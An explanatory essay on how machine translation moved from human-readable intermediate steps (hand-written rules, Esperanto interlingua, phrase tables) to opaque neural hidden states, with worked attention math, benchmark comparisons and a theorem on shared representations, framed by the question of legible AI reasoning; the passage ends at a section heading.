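# Unreadable internal representations in neural machine translation and what they mean for AI safety

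## How a translation system gets from one language to another

Machine translation is the use of computers to translate text from one language into another. People use it mostly to get information they could not otherwise read. Google Translate alone handles hundreds of billions of words a day in more than 100 languages, according to *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026). The standard systems today are neural networks, which turn the source sentence into arrays of numbers, compute on those arrays, and produce a sentence in the target language. These arrays, called the network's internal representation, carry whatever the network has extracted from the source. Nobody can read them directly, and printouts of the numbers for sentences on unrelated subjects look much alike.

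Earlier translation systems had intermediate steps that a person could read. Developers gave those steps up about a decade ago because neural systems translated better. The choice matters again today because AI models that reason at length before they answer may start reasoning in forms that people cannot read.

### Intermediate steps that people could read

For the first few decades, linguists and programmers wrote translation systems by hand. *Methods of Linguistic Analysis in Machine Translation* (Hutchins, 1984) sorts their designs into direct, transfer and interlingual systems.

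A direct system is built for one pair of languages and analyses the source text only as far as that pair requires. The best-known early example is a Russian-English demonstration that Georgetown University and IBM gave in 1954, with 250 Russian words and six rules. Two rules kept or inverted the word order, two chose a translation by looking at the next or the previous word, and two dropped or inserted a word. Anybody could read those rules, but the system did not stay readable as it grew. The Georgetown group went on to write a program for one body of text, try it on another and patch it, until they had what Hutchins calls a program of "intractable complexity". The two systems they delivered in 1964 stayed basically unchanged until the early 1970s.

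A transfer system analyses the source sentence into an abstract structure that still belongs to the source language, converts this into a matching structure for the target language, and generates text from that. An interlingual system has only two stages. It analyses the sentence into an interlingua, a representation of meaning common to all the languages the system translates, and generates the target text from that. For example, French has two verbs for the English *know*, *connaître* for acquaintance and *savoir* for knowledge of facts. A transfer system can leave *know* ambiguous when it analyses the English and choose between the two meanings when it converts the structure into French. An interlingual system has to choose during the analysis, because some of its languages may use different words for the two meanings.

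An interlingua requires that labour but reduces the number of components. Kay (1997) points out that translating in both directions between every pair of *n* languages takes *n*(*n* − 1) systems, or 90 for ten languages. With an interlingua, ten languages need only 20 programs, ten that translate into it and ten that translate out of it, but most researchers still preferred transfer.

The interlingual project that put most weight on readability was Distributed Language Translation (DLT), which the Dutch software house BSO piloted from 1984 to 1990. Its founder, Toon Witkam, was an aeronautical engineer who knew of Esperanto only as a "perfectly regular" language. Witkam (2006), in *History and Heritage of the DLT (Distributed Language Translation) project*, recalls having the idea in 1979 of using Esperanto as the standard interface between all the languages of the European Community. The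 sender's computer would translate a text into Esperanto, the network would carry the Esperanto, and the receiver's computer would translate it into the receiver's language. Witkam (1981), in *Natural Language Translation in Information Distribution Networks*, called the two halves "encoders and decoders", the terms researchers now use for the halves of a neural system.

Legibility was a design requirement. The linguists and dictionary writers who would maintain the system for years needed easy access to its core, and this, argued Witkam (1988), in *DLT*, called for an interlingua that was "directly legible". The prototype that BSO showed to the press in December 1987 knew 2,000 English words and took seven steps to reach French:

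1. It parsed the English sentence into trees that show which word depends on which.
2. About 250 rules converted these into Esperanto trees with no regard to meaning, sometimes with a large number of formally possible results.
3. It ranked the results against a store of some 75,000 pairs of related Esperanto words.
4. It asked the user which reading was right.
5. About 500 further rules led from Esperanto to French.
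6. It chose between competing French words, again with the help of the Esperanto store.
7. It put the words into French order.

In step 4, the screen listed the candidate readings translated back into English, and the user picked one without seeing any Esperanto. Nobody could intervene on the French side.

Legible intermediate text lets a person see which choice the system made, but the choice can still be wrong. A phrase like "a simple model" can mean an uncomplicated simulation or a naive mannequin. In a blind test that a team at Brigham Young University ran in early 1987, without the user help that the design relied on, the step from English to Esperanto picked the right translation 32% of the time, from an average of 18 alternatives. Witkam (1987) reports in *Interlingual MT* that professional translators had marked another 12% of the choices as equally reasonable.

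BSO and the Dutch government spent up to 6 million ecu (the forerunner of the euro) on the pilot. A commercial version would have cost between 18 million and more than 200 million, depending on the number of languages and the kind of text, and no investor came forward. By then the team had dropped nearly all of the modifications meant to rid Esperanto of ambiguity and had turned to large collections of translated text as the source of knowledge. In 1989 Witkam told an IBM seminar that dictionaries could be thrown away, and won second prize for the most heretical paper. First prize went to Robert Mercer, whose group at IBM had just presented statistical machine translation.

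### Statistical systems and their tables

A statistical system learns from sentences paired with their human translations. To translate a foreign sentence F, it searches for the English sentence E that maximises P(F | E) × P(E). The first factor, the translation model, measures how well E accounts for F, and the second, the language model, measures how plausible E is as English. A lecture from the University of Toronto (2026) links the two sentences by summing over all the ways their words might line up.

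Such an alignment is easy to read. The University of Notre Dame's *Machine Translation* (2021) pairs "sus asociados no son fuertes" with "his associates are not strong" and writes the alignment of the five words as (1, 2, 4, 3, 5). The third Spanish word, *no*, goes with the fourth English word, *not*, and the fourth Spanish word, *son*, goes with the third English word, *are*. Phrase-based systems, the dominant kind before neural networks, used such alignments to build a table of short phrases with their translations and probabilities. To translate a sentence, they split it into phrases, looked up translations for each, tried different orders and kept the combination with the best total score.

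A person could inspect the alignments, the phrase table and the word-sequence counts behind the language model. Nobody would read the whole table, but an engineer could find the row that caused a bad translation and delete it. The system also needed a great deal of upkeep. Lecture slides from Masaryk University list separately designed components, hand-made features for particular quirks of language, and tables of equivalent phrases, with the effort repeated for each language pair.

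### One sentence through a neural network

Jurafsky and Martin use the sentence "The green witch arrived", which in Spanish is "Llegó la bruja verde". The verb moves to the front and the adjective moves behind its noun, so a word-by-word replacement would fail.

The system first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, commonly of 8,000 to 32,000 entries. Each word here is probably one token, while a rare word would be split into several. An embedding layer then replaces each token with a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. In *Neural Machine Translation*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2020) treat this as the radical departure from statistical systems, which use discrete symbols throughout. A vector can lie anywhere between those for *witch* and another word, whereas a statistical system's phrase table has only separate entries.

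The four vectors now pass through the encoder, the part of the network that turns the source sentence into hidden states. A hidden state is the vector at one layer and one word position. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current systems, every encoder layer mixes information between positions through an operation called attention and then transforms each position separately. After a few layers, the vector that began as *witch* also depends on *green*, *arrived* and the word order. If each vector has 512 numbers and the encoder has six layers, the layer outputs alone come to 12,288 numbers for a four-word sentence, before the system produces the first Spanish word.

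The decoder, the part that produces the target sentence, writes one token at a time. At each step it has the Spanish words so far and draws on the encoder's output through attention:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q ("queries") comes from the decoder's hidden states. K ("keys") and V ("values") come from the encoder's final hidden states and have one row for each source token. The network computes all three by multiplying hidden states by matrices of learned weights. The length of a key is d. The softmax function turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total.

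Suppose, with invented numbers, that the source is just "green witch" and the decoder is about to write the noun. Its query is (1, 2, 0, 1), the key for *green* is (1, 0, 3, 1), and the key for *witch* is (0, 2, 1, 2). Multiplying the query by each key position by position and adding up the products gives a score of 2 for *green* and 6 for *witch*. Dividing both scores by the square root of the key length (√4 = 2) gives 1 and 3. Softmax turns these into weights of 2.72 / 22.80 = 0.12 and 20.09 / 22.80 = 0.88. If the value vectors are (4, 0) for *green* and (1, 2) for *witch*, the result is 0.12 × (4, 0) + 0.88 × (1, 2), or about (1.36, 1.76). The decoder continues with this blend, which is mostly *witch* with some *green*. A real layer performs several such operations in parallel, each with its own weights, and a decoder has several layers.

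The decoder's last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Taking the most probable token each time can lead to a poor sentence, because a likely first word may have less likely continuations. Jurafsky and Martin show this with a toy language of two words. "Yes" is the more likely first word, at 0.5 against 0.4 for "ok". But the best sequence starting with "ok" has a total probability of 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, while the best starting with "yes" has only 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. Translation systems therefore mostly use beam search, which keeps the best partial translations at every step, generally between five and ten of them.

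The weights come from training on sentence pairs. The training program feeds in a source sentence and its correct translation up to some point, then reads the probability *p* that the network gives to the correct next token. The penalty is −log *p*, and the program adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it.

This penalty explains why the hidden states are unreadable. It depends only on the output probabilities, so training never favours readable hidden states over unreadable ones. The individual numbers do not need a fixed meaning either. Swapping the second and third numbers in the query and in both keys above leaves the scores at 2 and 6. If a network's weights were shuffled consistently in this way, the numbers inside it would look different, but it would translate exactly as before.

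### A set of vectors, where there used to be one

Early neural translators worked the way popular accounts often describe, compressing a sentence into a single code for its meaning. They used recurrent networks, which process a sentence word by word and update one hidden state after each word. The decoder received only the final state. The University of Notre Dame's *Machine Translation* (2023) says that one such model "kind of does work", then cites Ray Mooney's more strongly worded complaint that nobody can cram a whole sentence's meaning into one vector.

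Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected the same bottleneck and introduced attention to remove it. Their encoder keeps one vector for each source word, built from a forward and a backward pass over the sentence, and the decoder computes a new weighted sum of these vectors for each word it writes. They trained this model and a single-vector model on the same English-French data. On all test sentences, the single-vector model scored 17.82 and the attention model 26.75 on BLEU, an automatic measure from 0 to 100 of overlap with a human translation. The single-vector model's scores fell sharply as sentences grew longer. One test sentence ends by saying that a doctor may admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker at a hospital", which the single-vector model translated into French as "based on his state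 of health".

In every attention-based system since, the encoder passes the decoder a table of numbers with one row per source token, so longer sentences produce larger tables. No single vector in the table is the meaning of the sentence. Anyone comparing the representations of two sentences must first choose how to reduce each table to a comparable form, for instance by averaging its rows, and that choice can affect the result.

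### Serving many languages

One way to extend a neural system to many languages is to give each language its own encoder and decoder. *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* (Johnson, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes several earlier attempts of this kind, including one that placed a single shared attention mechanism between all the encoders and all the decoders. Every encoder has to produce vectors that every decoder can use, so the internal representation passed between them is the closest neural counterpart to DLT's Esperanto.

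Johnson and colleagues used one encoder and one decoder for all languages and put an artificial token in front of the source sentence to name the target language. With the token for Spanish, "Hello, how are you?" becomes "Hola, ¿cómo estás?". The source language needs no token, because the network learns to recognise it from the words. Google supported more than 100 languages at the time, so a separate model for each pair would in theory have meant about 10,000 models. Even translation to and from English alone needed over 200.

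The representation is still in the encoder's output, but the same weights now produce it for every language. Researchers have to measure whether a Japanese sentence and its Korean translation have similar representations. The target-language tag affects how to read such measurements because it enters with the source text, so the hidden states for an English sentence can differ depending on whether the output will be Spanish or Korean. In the variant that Jurafsky and Martin describe, the target tag goes to the decoder, so the encoder's output cannot depend on it.

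The shared network also removed a readable step. To translate Portuguese into Spanish, developers had typically used pivot translation, which translates the Portuguese into English and then the English into Spanish. Anybody could read the intermediate English. A shared network trained only on Portuguese-English and English-Spanish pairs could translate Portuguese directly into Spanish, which researchers call zero-shot translation. Its intermediate steps are hidden states rather than English text.

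A general language model, trained to continue text of all kinds, will also translate on request. The prompt contains an instruction and the source sentence, and the model continues it with the translation. The recurrent model in the University of Notre Dame notes was an early example of a similar approach. It treated the source sentence, a separator and the translation as one long string, and its state just after the separator represented the whole source sentence. Current language models are transformers and do not compress the source sentence into a single state. Each new word depends, at every layer, on hidden states from all the earlier positions, including those of the instruction. These models also have no separate encoder, so there is no connection between encoder and decoder to examine. The internal representation is spread over the whole network, and researchers have to find out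 by experiment which layers represent meaning more than English or Spanish words.

### What "opaque" can mean

People who call such systems opaque may have any of three conditions in mind, and they call for different evidence.

People generally cannot tell what a hidden state represents by looking at its numbers, whether there are two of them, as in the vector (1.36, 1.76), or 512. From here on, "opaque intermediate state" means a hidden state that affects the output but whose content a person cannot read by inspection. That content may or may not be recoverable by other means.

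Hidden states can often be read, but only with a trained tool. This is usually a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as the tense of the verb, from hidden states. If the probe predicts tense well on new sentences, the states contain information about tense. But the reader then depends on the probe, which can be wrong about a particular sentence and can pick up information that the translation network never uses.

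Finally, part of a model can be readable without anyone having shown that it drives the output. Attention weights are the standard example in translation. Bahdanau and colleagues plotted theirs as a grid, with source words along one side and target words along the other, and the grids look like the alignments of a statistical system. For "European Economic Area", the weights jump ahead to *Area* for the French *zone* and then step back one word at a time, as a linguist would draw it. A high weight at *Area* means that the vector at that position counted for a lot, but they describe each source vector as containing information about the whole sentence, with a focus on the words nearby. They supported the grids by their agreement with intuition, which is weaker evidence than changing a weight and checking whether the French changes with it.

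DLT had none of these problems. Its Esperanto was ordinary text that anyone who knew the language could read, and the receiving computer got nothing else from the sender. Any error in the Esperanto would therefore carry over into the French, and the computer could only guess at anything the Esperanto left out. Pivot translation through English also passes only readable text between its two halves, even when both are neural networks.

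## Comparisons of systems: why unreadable representations won

In 2014 the best translation systems were still phrase-based. By 2017 Google, the software company Systran and the World Intellectual Property Organization had adopted neural systems, as Koehn and Knowles note in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017). The case for switching rested largely on BLEU scores from shared test sets. Those scores were close at first, and under some conditions phrase-based systems still scored higher after the switch.

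### The first scores

The early comparisons used English-French data from the 2014 Workshop on Machine Translation (WMT) competition. The test set has 3,003 news sentences. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) trained on 12 million sentence pairs. One recurrent network turned the English sentence into 8,000 numbers, and a second wrote the French from those numbers alone. Bahdanau and colleagues ran their attention model on the same test set, and both teams compared their models with a phrase-based baseline.

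| System | BLEU |
|---|---|
| One single-vector network | 26.17 |
| One attention network, after longer training | 28.45 |
| One single-vector network, English sentence reversed | 30.59 |
| Phrase-based baseline | 33.30 |
| Five single-vector networks combined, English sentence reversed | 34.81 |
| Phrase-based baseline, with the five networks rescoring its candidates | 36.5 |
| Best WMT 2014 entry, phrase-based | 37.0 |

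No single network beat the baseline, but Sutskever and colleagues beat it by 1.5 points with a combination of five networks that differed in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. The best phrase-based entry of that year still scored 2.2 points higher than the combination.

Both teams' neural networks could output only words from a fixed list, of 80,000 French words for one and 30,000 for the other, and they put a placeholder in place of any other word. This limit had little to do with how a network represents meaning. On test sentences with no word outside the list, the best attention model scored 36.15 and the phrase-based system 35.63, even though the phrase-based system was also trained on 418 million words of additional text in one language. Splitting rare words into pieces, as current systems do, later removed most of the vocabulary limit.

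Feeding the English sentence in backwards raised the BLEU score by 4.4 points. Sutskever and colleagues guessed that reversal makes training easier by putting the first English words close to the first French words, but they said they had no complete explanation. They were surprised that it also helped with long sentences. Their scores did not fall for sentences of up to about 35 words and dropped only slightly on the longest ones, whereas the single-vector model that Bahdanau and colleagues trained had done badly on long sentences. Sutskever and colleagues had no phrase table to inspect for the reason reversal helped, so they judged it by the score.

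### What bilingual judges found

Human judges at the 2016 WMT competition also favoured neural systems. These systems competed in 9 of the 12 translation directions, winning four and tying for first or second place in the other five. *A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation* (Isabelle, Cherry and Foster, 2017) cites this result and a 2016 comparison by Junczys-Dowmunt and colleagues, in which neural systems had higher BLEU scores than strong phrase-based ones in 30 translation directions on United Nations texts.

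To find out what exactly had improved, Isabelle and colleagues wrote 108 short English sentences, each built around one construction that works differently in French. They asked three native speakers of French to judge only how that construction was translated. For "The repeated calls from his mother should have alerted us," the judges had to say whether the French verb agreed with its subject, *calls*, even though *mother* is closer to it. All three gave the same answer for 89% of the translations.

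The researchers' phrase-based system got 31% of the test right, and their neural system, trained on the same data, got 53%. Google's production system, which had just become neural, got 68%. It had at least eight encoder layers, compared with one in the researchers' neural system, and between 100 and 1,000 times as much training data. Two months earlier, Google's old system had got four sentences right on a 35-sentence version of the test.

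Most of the neural system's gain over the phrase-based system trained on the same data was in word forms that depend on other words in the sentence, such as verb endings, where the success rate rose from 16% to 72%. Google's system also translated all six sentences like "The girl whom he was dancing with is rich", where French has to move *with* to the front of the clause. The other systems got none of these right. No system correctly translated "John misses Mary", which French reverses to "Mary manque à John". The phrase-based system, which can store an idiom whole, did best on common idioms. It got half of them right, while Google's system got a third and the other neural system got none.

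The difference hardly showed in BLEU scores. The phrase-based system trained on more French text scored 36.5 on the WMT test set, against 36.9 for the neural system, but got only 32% of the challenge sentences right.

Isabelle and colleagues designed the challenge set to be hard for phrase-based systems, choosing sentences partly from their long experience of what such systems get wrong. They also kept the sentences short and the words common, which avoided two known weaknesses of neural systems. The jump from 31% to 53% is therefore good evidence that neural systems had learned grammar that phrase-based systems missed, but a poor estimate of how much ordinary French translations had improved.

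The researchers built the test partly because neural systems were opaque. Developers had usually known what a statistical system handled badly, and why. This was harder to tell with a neural system, so the researchers wrote test sentences to find out.

### Where the neural systems lost

Koehn and Knowles compared standard neural and phrase-based software on the same data and looked for conditions under which the neural system failed, one of which was unfamiliar text. They trained German-English systems of both kinds on each of five collections (law, medicine, IT, the Koran and subtitles) and tested each system on the other four. The phrase-based system had the higher BLEU score in 17 of the 20 combinations. On legal text, for example, the phrase-based system trained on medical text scored 10.2 and the neural one scored 3.9.

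Translations with either of those scores would be of little use to a reader, but the two kinds of system fail differently. Given the German for "Look around you", the phrase-based medical system produced "Schaue by dich around", which is visibly broken. The neural system trained on the Koran produced "Take heed of your own souls", which is good English but has nothing to do with the source. Koehn and Knowles were especially worried about people who use machine translation to get the gist of a text, because they have no way of noticing this second kind of error.

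The same thing happened with single words. The phrase-based system had no entry for *einkesselte*, a German verb meaning that the police closed in on a man, so it left the word in German. The neural system wrote that the police "stabbed" him. On average, the neural system was better with words it had never seen, getting 60.1% right against 53.2%, so its users got fewer errors of this kind but less warning of them. It also dropped more words, about 3,800 of the 64,000 in the test, compared with 2,300 for the phrase-based system.

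The neural system also did poorly with little training data. Trained on 0.4 million words of English-Spanish text, it scored 1.6, while the phrase-based system scored 16.4. It translated "A Republican strategy to counter the re-election of Obama" into Spanish that meant roughly "A coordinating body for the announcement of self-determination". It overtook the phrase-based system at around 15 million words. With all 386 million words, it led by 31.1 to 28.4, or by 31.1 to 30.4 when the phrase-based system also used a language model built from two billion words.

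Phrase-based translation also remained better for sentences of 60 or more tokens. For sentences of more than 80 tokens, the neural translations were about 14% too short. Widening the beam search normally helps a phrase-based system, but beyond a certain width it made the neural translations worse, mainly because it favoured short ones.

Koehn and Knowles also tested whether attention weights show which source word each output word translates, as people had assumed. For each output word, they checked whether the source word with the highest weight matched the one picked by a conventional alignment program. The two agreed for between 72.5% and 78% of words in five of six translation directions, but for only 14.9% from German into English. In the example they print, every weight is one word away from where it should be, and they knew of no intuitive explanation. That system still translated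 well, so an engineer who relied on the weights to understand it would have been misled.

"Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation" adds a seventh challenge at the end of its list, without testing it. It describes neural systems as "much less interpretable" because the reason for a choice of word is "buried in large matrices of real-numbered values".

### One network instead of thousands

Neural systems were also easier to extend to new languages. A service for 100 languages has 9,900 translation directions, most of which have few translated sentences to train on. One encoder and one decoder per language would cover all of these directions with 200 components, and the shared network of Johnson and colleagues covers them with a single model.

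A hand-written interlingua should have brought a similar saving, but Johnson and colleagues say that building one system to translate reliably between several languages had been too difficult.

Google researchers compared shared models with 12 separate models on 12 language pairs from the company's own data. The separate models had 3 billion parameters (learned weights) in total. A single shared model with 255 million parameters had an average loss of 5.6% in BLEU, and one with 650 million parameters cut the loss to 2.5%. Training the shared model took about a twelfth of the computing time. In the smallest shared model, the loss varied by language pair, with English to Japanese falling from 23.66 to 21.10 and English to Spanish from 34.50 to 34.25. Google gave up a little quality for a much simpler operation, whereas quality had been the main attraction from 2014 to 2016.

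### What a readable pivot costs

Pivot translation through English also covers every direction with far fewer systems, and its intermediate text is readable. But according to Johnson and colleagues, translation takes twice as long and quality can suffer from going through English.

Translating through English can reduce quality by losing the distinction between the French *tu* and *vous*. *Tu* is for a friend or a child, and *vous* is for a stranger or several people, but English uses *you* for both. Suppose somebody writes "Tu viens demain ?" to a friend who reads Spanish, which also has a familiar *tú* and a formal *usted*. The French is first translated as "Are you coming tomorrow?", so the English-Spanish system has no information about which form to use. If it chooses *usted*, the message will sound oddly stiff. A person checking the English would find no mistake, because it is a correct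 translation of the French. Even when the intermediate text is readable, a checker needs to compare it with the source to see what was lost.

Hidden states can encode the difference between *tu* and *vous*, but training does not necessarily make them do so. Training only on French-English and English-Spanish pairs will rarely penalise a network for discarding this difference, since the correct English is the same for both pronouns. Training on French-Spanish pairs would penalise the network for discarding it.

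The BLEU lost by pivoting depends heavily on the data. Lyu, Son and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Modularized Multilingual NMT to Meet Industrial Demands*, used European Parliament debates, and Lu, Keung and colleagues (2018), in *A neural interlingua for multilingual machine translation*, used United Nations documents. The table compares one translation direction from each paper with Google's result for Portuguese and Spanish.

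| Test | Pivot through English | System trained on direct pairs | Neither pivot nor direct pairs (zero-shot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues, Portuguese to Spanish | 30.91 | 31.50 | 24.75 |
| Lyu and colleagues, Spanish to French | 30.37 | 32.90 | 31.91 |
| Lu and colleagues, Spanish to French | 31.84 | 41.38 | 30.08 |

Translating through a readable step lowered Google's BLEU score by 0.6 points. It lowered scores by 0.9 to 2.8 points across the six translation directions that Lyu and colleagues tested, and by 6 to 12 points across six directions on United Nations text. The larger drop may be partly because United Nations documents are full of set phrases, which a direct system can learn whole but a pivot system can reproduce only by chance. BLEU is also a poor measure of the *tu* problem, since a wrong pronoun and verb ending change only a word or two.

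Google's shared network, the unreadable alternative to the pivot, was worse at first. Without any Portuguese-Spanish sentence pairs in training, it scored six points below the pivot on those languages, and from Spanish to Japanese it scored 9.14 against the pivot's 18.00. It beat the pivot on Portuguese-Spanish, with a score of 31.77, only after some further training on real sentence pairs. This training used about a tenth of the pairs that the direct system had used, and the network translated twice as fast as the pivot. For two languages with no translated text between them, going through readable English was still the better choice in these tests.

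### Interlinguas made of vectors

Johnson and colleagues plotted their shared network's internal vectors and saw signs that the network had formed a kind of interlingua by itself. Other groups set out to build one.

Lu and colleagues at Amazon gave each language its own encoder and decoder and put a single shared layer in between. The layer turns a sentence of any length into 50 vectors of 512 numbers each. The decoders get nothing else from the source sentence, and there are no language tags, so the layer has the same place in this system as Esperanto had in DLT.

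A shared layer alone did not lead the languages to share representations. Lu and colleagues first trained their model only on pairs with English on one side. German input always went to the English decoder and English input always went to a different one. Because no decoder handled both, nothing in training pushed an English sentence and its German translation toward similar vectors. Lu and colleagues then added a task in which the model had to reproduce sentences in their original language, which sent English input to the English decoder too. Zero-shot translation between French and Russian scored below 1 without this task, and adding it raised the French-to-Russian score to 18.24.

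A shared network of the Google type had scored 8.77 in that direction and a pivot system 20.87, though Lu and colleagues took both scores from an earlier paper rather than rerunning the systems. In all six zero-shot directions, their interlingua scored at least about twice as high as the shared network and 1 to 8 points below the pivot system. In the directions it was trained on, it lost about a point between English and French, where data was plentiful, and gained up to two points for Finnish and Russian.

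They also used the layer to classify customer reviews. A classifier trained on the vectors of English reviews sorted German ones into positive and negative with 89.2% accuracy and French ones with 91.1%. These scores are weak evidence that the vectors mean the same in every language, because 86.7% of the German reviews and 88.5% of the French ones were positive. A program that labelled every review positive would have come within three points of the classifier.

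Escolano, Costa-jussà and Fonollosa (2019), in *From bilingual to multilingual Neural-based Machine Translation by Incremental Training*, had no shared layer. They added a term to the training penalty that pushes two separate encoders toward matching representations. For languages X and Y the total penalty is

L = L_XX + L_YY + L_XY + L_YX + d

The first two terms penalise errors in reproducing a sentence in its own language, the next two penalise errors in translation, and *d* measures how far apart the encoders' representations are. Obvious choices for *d*, such as the distance between the vectors, failed because the encoders learned to represent all sentences identically, which is the easiest way to make translations match. The decoders could then use only the words they had already written. Setting *d* to 1 minus the correlation between the two sets of representations avoided this collapse,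 because it lets each language occupy its own region of the space.

Scores improved where data was scarce. With 200,000 sentence pairs, the English-to-Turkish score rose from 11.85 to 12.56 and the Turkish-to-English score from 14.31 to 14.82. With about six million pairs, the English-to-Russian score fell from 32.33 to 29.48. Escolano and colleagues also added Kazakh by training only a new encoder, although its scores of around 4 are too low for practical use.

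The English and Turkish encoders did not really learn a shared representation. The English decoder reconstructed English sentences almost perfectly from the English encoder's vectors, with a BLEU score of 90.5, but scored only 14.8 when given the Turkish encoder's vectors for the Turkish translations of the same sentences. Some gap is expected because copying is easier than translating, but with a true interlingua, the two encoders' vectors would have been indistinguishable to the decoder.

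Lyu and colleagues, from the Korean company Kakao Enterprise, dropped the special machinery. They gave each language its own encoder and decoder and trained these in every combination, including pairs without English. With four languages and equal amounts of data for all 12 directions, separate models averaged 25.37, one fully shared network 23.12 and the modular system 25.98. With larger networks, the shared network averaged 26.90 and the modular system 27.17, so the shared network had scored lower mostly because it was too small.

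They then added French to a finished modular system, using only English-French pairs and leaving the English modules unchanged. Translation between French and the other three languages worked without further training and beat the pivot through English in five of six directions, which none of the other zero-shot systems above had done. However, the system grows with every added language and requires translated text between languages other than English. When Lyu and colleagues trained only on pairs that included English, the modular system lost its lead over separate models.

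These designs were easier to maintain and, in some conditions, translated better, but they were no more readable. The shared layer in Lu and colleagues' system holds 25,600 numbers for every sentence, and a linguist who finds a mistranslation can no more correct it there than in any other network. DLT's linguists could read their interlingua because it was made of words, not because all the languages shared it.

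### Did developers trade readability for quality?

Developers lost readability as a side effect of removing hand-built components, and their own papers do not describe a decision to trade it away. Sutskever and colleagues wanted a general method for turning one sequence into another that assumed as little as possible about the structure of either, and hoped to use it on other problems. Bahdanau and colleagues wanted a single network trained as a whole instead of many small components tuned separately, and they offered their attention grids as a way to inspect the result. Johnson and colleagues list simplicity, better translation for languages with little data, and zero-shot translation. Lyu and colleagues focus on upkeep and running costs. The loss of readability comes up in the papers by Koehn and Knowles and by Isabelle and colleagues, which tested existing systems and treat it as a practical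 problem in need of better tools.

It is harder to settle whether the systems got better because they were opaque. The best evidence that they did not is an experiment in which Sutskever and colleagues used their networks to rescore the phrase-based system's 1,000 best candidates for each sentence. The combination scored 36.5, more than the networks alone. Every candidate came from the phrase table, so an engineer could still have traced each piece of French to its entry, and only the choice among the candidates was opaque. A perfect choice from the same lists would have scored about 45, so the readable part of the system was already producing much better translations than its own scoring could pick out.

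That approach had limits, though. The phrase-based systems that Isabelle and colleagues tested already contained a neural scoring component but still got only about 31% of the challenge sentences right. Isabelle and colleagues attribute much of the neural advantage to context, because a phrase-based system judges fluency a few words at a time. Koehn and Knowles add that similar words have similar vectors, so what a network learns about one carries over to another. Neither advantage depends on people being unable to read the vectors. Attention raised the score of Bahdanau's model by nine points and also made the model more readable, by adding the one part of the network that people could more or less follow.

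Some results suggest that making representations readable itself lowers translation quality. Passing a sentence through English words lowered the score in all the comparisons with direct systems above. Escolano and colleagues also tried making the encoder pick its output from fixed tables of vectors, which are closer to a vocabulary than unrestricted vectors are. This cut their ordinary translation system's score from 12.03 to 8.14 for Turkish to English and from 8.32 to 2.89 for English to Turkish. The training set was small, and the vectors in the tables were no more readable than any others, so the experiment shows that limiting the set of symbols lowered quality but leaves open how much making them readable would lower it. None of these groups trained a neural system to be both readable and accurate.

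## Theory: the limits of a representation common to all languages

Attempts to build an interlingua out of vectors only partly succeeded. In *On Learning Language-Invariant Representations for Universal Machine Translation*, Zhao, Hu and Risteski (2020) proved that, under some important conditions, there is a limit that no amount of data or computing power can remove.

### A floor under the error rate

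Suppose a model translates German and Nepali into English. Its decoder produces the English using only the encoder's output. Every source sentence has exactly one correct translation, and any other output counts as an error.

The theorem uses total variation distance to measure how far two whole collections of sentences differ. This distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the German-English text is half weather reports and half sports news, while the Nepali-English text is 90% weather and 10% sports. Suppose also that, within each subject, the two collections contain the same English sentences in the same proportions. The event "this is a weather report" then has probability 0.5 in one collection and 0.9 in the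 other. No other event has a larger gap, so the distance between the English sides is 0.4.

An encoder is an ε-universal language mapping if the hidden representations of German sentences and those of Nepali sentences are at most ε apart by the same measure. If ε is small, the representation contains little information about the source language. A program guessing the language from the representation, with both languages equally likely, would be right at most (1 + ε)/2 of the time, which is 55% for ε = 0.1.

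If *d* is the distance between the two sets of correct English sentences, then for any decoder

Err(German) + Err(Nepali) ≥ *d* − ε

where Err is the share of sentences that the system gets wrong. With *d* = 0.4 and ε = 0.1, the two error rates add up to at least 0.3, so at least one of them is 0.15 or more.

The proof uses the triangle inequality, by which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The direct route here runs from the correct English for the German texts to the correct English for the Nepali texts, and its length is 0.4. The detour goes through what the system actually writes:

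1. From the correct English for the German texts to the system's output for them is at most Err(German), because the two differ only on the sentences that the system gets wrong.
2. From the output for German to the output for Nepali is at most ε. The decoder works only from the hidden representations, and no computation can make two distributions easier to tell apart than they already were. This is the data-processing inequality.
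3. From the output for Nepali to the correct English for the Nepali texts is at most Err(Nepali).

So 0.4 ≤ Err(German) + 0.1 + Err(Nepali). A decoder that receives nearly the same mix of representations from both languages has to produce nearly the same mix of weather and sports reports for both. Because the correct mixes are very different, it must get some of the reports wrong.

Zhao and colleagues extend this result to systems with many target languages. They let the representation keep the target-language tag and compare only sentences being translated into the same language. The worst translation direction then has an error rate of at least (*d* − ε)/2, using the largest *d*. If every pair of collections differs by 0.4 and ε is 0.1, the error rate is at least 0.15 both in the worst direction and on average over all directions.

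### Why working systems do not contradict the theorem

An error rate of 0.15 is less serious than it sounds, because the theorem counts any mismatch between strings as an error. Writing "Hi" where the correct translation is "Hello" counts as much as translating football as rain. Good human translators often word the same sentence differently, so by this standard every system in the comparisons above would already have an error rate far above 0.15.

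The bound also depends on the training collections having different content. When they are translations of the same documents, *d* is close to 0 and the bound is trivial. The United Nations and European Parliament data in the earlier experiments are close to this case. Zhao and colleagues expect problems when one language pair has text on many subjects and another has only, say, product reviews, which is common for languages with little translated text.

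The theorem allows an interlingua in the ordinary sense, where an encoder gives every sentence and its translation exactly the same vector. In the example, the distributions of German and Nepali vectors would still be 0.4 apart, because the German texts contain more sport, and the floor would be 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. The theorem rules out combining perfect translation with an encoder that hides the source language more thoroughly than the subject matter allows. A training penalty that pushes all German vectors and all Nepali vectors toward the same overall distribution can run into this limit, but one that compares each sentence only with its own translation need not. In any case, trained systems keep measurable traces of the source language, which raises ε and lowers the floor.

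The decoder can also avoid the bound by using the source sentence along with the shared representation. General-purpose language models translate in roughly this way.

### When a few language pairs are enough

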